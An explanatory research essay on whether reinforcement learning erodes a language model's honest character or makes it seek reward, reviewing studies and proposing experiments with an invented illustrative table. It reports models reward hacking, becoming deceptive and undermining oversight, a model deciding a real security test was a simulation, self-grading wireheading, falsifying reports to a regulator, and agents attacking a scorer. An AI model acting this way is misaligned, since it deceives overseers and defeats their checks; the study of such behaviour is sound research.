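The timing fits the persona view well, since a model that takes on the persona of a cheater should acquire a cheater's other habits at the same time. But when Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active.

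A comment on the forum post *RL creates split personas* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks from its own production environments. The model became strongly reward-seeking and showed much more awareness of graders and tests, but it did not become emergently misaligned. If the account is accurate, training can make a model seek reward without making it broadly misaligned.

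The post offers an explanation for such mixed results. Rewarding a cheat teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable on tasks like this one. Rewards for honest work elsewhere cancel the general lesson but leave much of the task-specific one in place. Suppose each rewarded cheat on a hard programming task adds one unit to a general tendency to cheat and one to a tendency specific to such tasks, while each rewarded honest answer elsewhere removes one unit of the general tendency. After ten of each, the general tendency is back where it began, but the specific one has grown by ten units.

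On this account, the character users meet in conversation could stay honest while the model acts as a different one in difficult programming work. The post's example is Claude Mythos 5, which recognised during a security test that publishing a harmful package on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. If no training task ever punished a model for hacking the real internet, training would have rewarded the belief that any internet that seems real is simulated.

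The post reports no new experiments, and its author is unsure whether split characters or a single wish to please the grader better explains the evidence. The two explanations differ in what they predict if the grader starts penalising cheating on programming tasks. A model that wants to please the grader should stop cheating as soon as it learns of the change, but one with a separate character for such tasks might keep cheating.

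A model that succeeds at raising its reward doesn't necessarily want reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let two small models grade their own work and used the grades as the reward. The models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially in summarising, where quality is a matter of judgement. A habit of writing down high grades could explain this without any desire for reward, since every high grade reinforced whatever had produced it.

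### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Answering this question requires a test for a motive, and researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, have come closest to one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed its grader would reward and kept the task the same.

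The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks in which the claim was true, because the model might have doubted the claim if it had only appeared in the prompt. Where the documents said that graders liked a certain programming style, they also said that somebody else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. Otherwise, a model that adopted the graders' style might have done so because it assumed users liked it too.

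They trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where each rate is the share of answers with the feature. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1.

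The researchers applied this method to saved versions of a model from an o3 training run that aimed only to improve ability, with no safety training. On questions of programming style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everybody it had read about.

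Honesty is a better test than programming style, which is harmless and where following the grader's preferences could be sensible. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In both, an early version of the model behaved much the same regardless of what behavior it believed the grader rewarded, while a late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief.

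The researchers also checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. The open model gpt-oss-120b's gap on one question of style rose from 33 points to 86 after another team trained it to hack its rewards. Three other copies were each trained to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Each generally sided most strongly with the authority it was trained to please.

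This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than flattery or cheating, because the model's behavior changed when only the supposed reward did. It still doesn't show why the model cares about reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants to avoid being modified, so Cotra's sycophant and her schemer could have the same gap. The gap also depends on which authority the grader is compared with. A small gap might mean that the model ignores graders, or that it cares about the other authority just as much.

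A defender of the persona view could reply that human text includes many students who write whatever the examiner wants to read, and that training selected one such persona. This reply is hard to refute, but the persona view didn't clearly predict the behaviour. A commenter on the split-personas post was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted differently about it.

Outside the laboratory, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed driven mainly by interest in how the scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers. This one case can't establish what caused that interest. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and both a determined human-like character and a pure reward-seeker might then have focused on the scoring.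 There was also no copy of the same model with less reinforcement learning for comparison.

### What erosion would look like

None of these results shows reinforcement learning eroding a character that earlier training had established. The o3 run comes closest, but the model had no safety training, so there may have been little trained honesty to lose. The model did become more sensitive to the grader. In OpenAI's earlier study of documents about good and bad AIs, the differences between copies largely disappeared in agent tests after reinforcement learning, but nobody compared the same copies on those tests before and after it. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on teaching Claude the reasons for good conduct, in which some of the benefits survived later reinforcement learning.

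Displacement of a model's trained character is therefore still a prediction, but growing attention to the grader has now been measured in one run. The two are easy to confuse because a model that attends to the grader might have kept its honest character and learned to depart from it only when the grader clearly rewards dishonesty, or it might have lost that character and stay honest only when honesty is rewarded.

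A long training run could distinguish these if researchers added a third copy to the method that Højmark and colleagues used, whose documents would state that honesty does not affect the grade. The figures below are invented and show the share of honest answers from a model that starts with a well-established honest character.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards honesty | Grader ignores honesty | Grader rewards dishonesty |
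|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| End, if the character survives but the model learns to follow graders | 98% | 88% | 35% |
| End, if the character wears away | 98% | 40% | 20% |

The middle column matters most, because a capable model would probably see an ordinary honesty test as the situation in the first column, where honesty improves in both cases. The documents would have to make dishonesty useful for something other than reward. Otherwise, a model with no concern for honesty might still tell the truth because lying is more work.

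Researchers would need to measure a model's traits, then repeat the measurement at regular intervals during reinforcement learning, without any more training on those traits. They should also train a second copy for just as long on tasks whose scoring it can't exploit. If honesty fell equally in both copies, long training on results would be enough to erode it. If it fell only in the first, flaws in the scoring would be the cause. A third copy that kept receiving 5% of its data from conversations about good traits would show whether continued training on the traits can preserve them.

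An average over all tasks could hide the change. If hard programming tasks make up 5% of the test, a model that cheats on 90% of them and 0.5% of everything else has about the same overall cheating rate as one that cheats on 5% of every kind of task. The researchers would have to report results for each kind of task separately and include long tasks like those used in training.

Internal measurements could give earlier warning of misalignment. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models' answers showed any misalignment. But their fine-tuning was brief, and they caution that longer training may change a network's representations enough to require other tools. If a persona vector weakens late in a run, the trait may have faded, or the network may just represent it differently.

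If honesty did fall, a brief retraining would help show how much had been lost. The researchers could train the final model on examples of honest work for 35 small updates, the number that restored GPT-4o after its training on insecure code, and then repeat the test in which the grader ignores honesty. A quick recovery on tasks unlike the examples would suggest that the model still had the honest character and that the earlier training had only stopped selecting it. If the model became honest only on tasks like the examples, the earlier training would have damaged the character itself.
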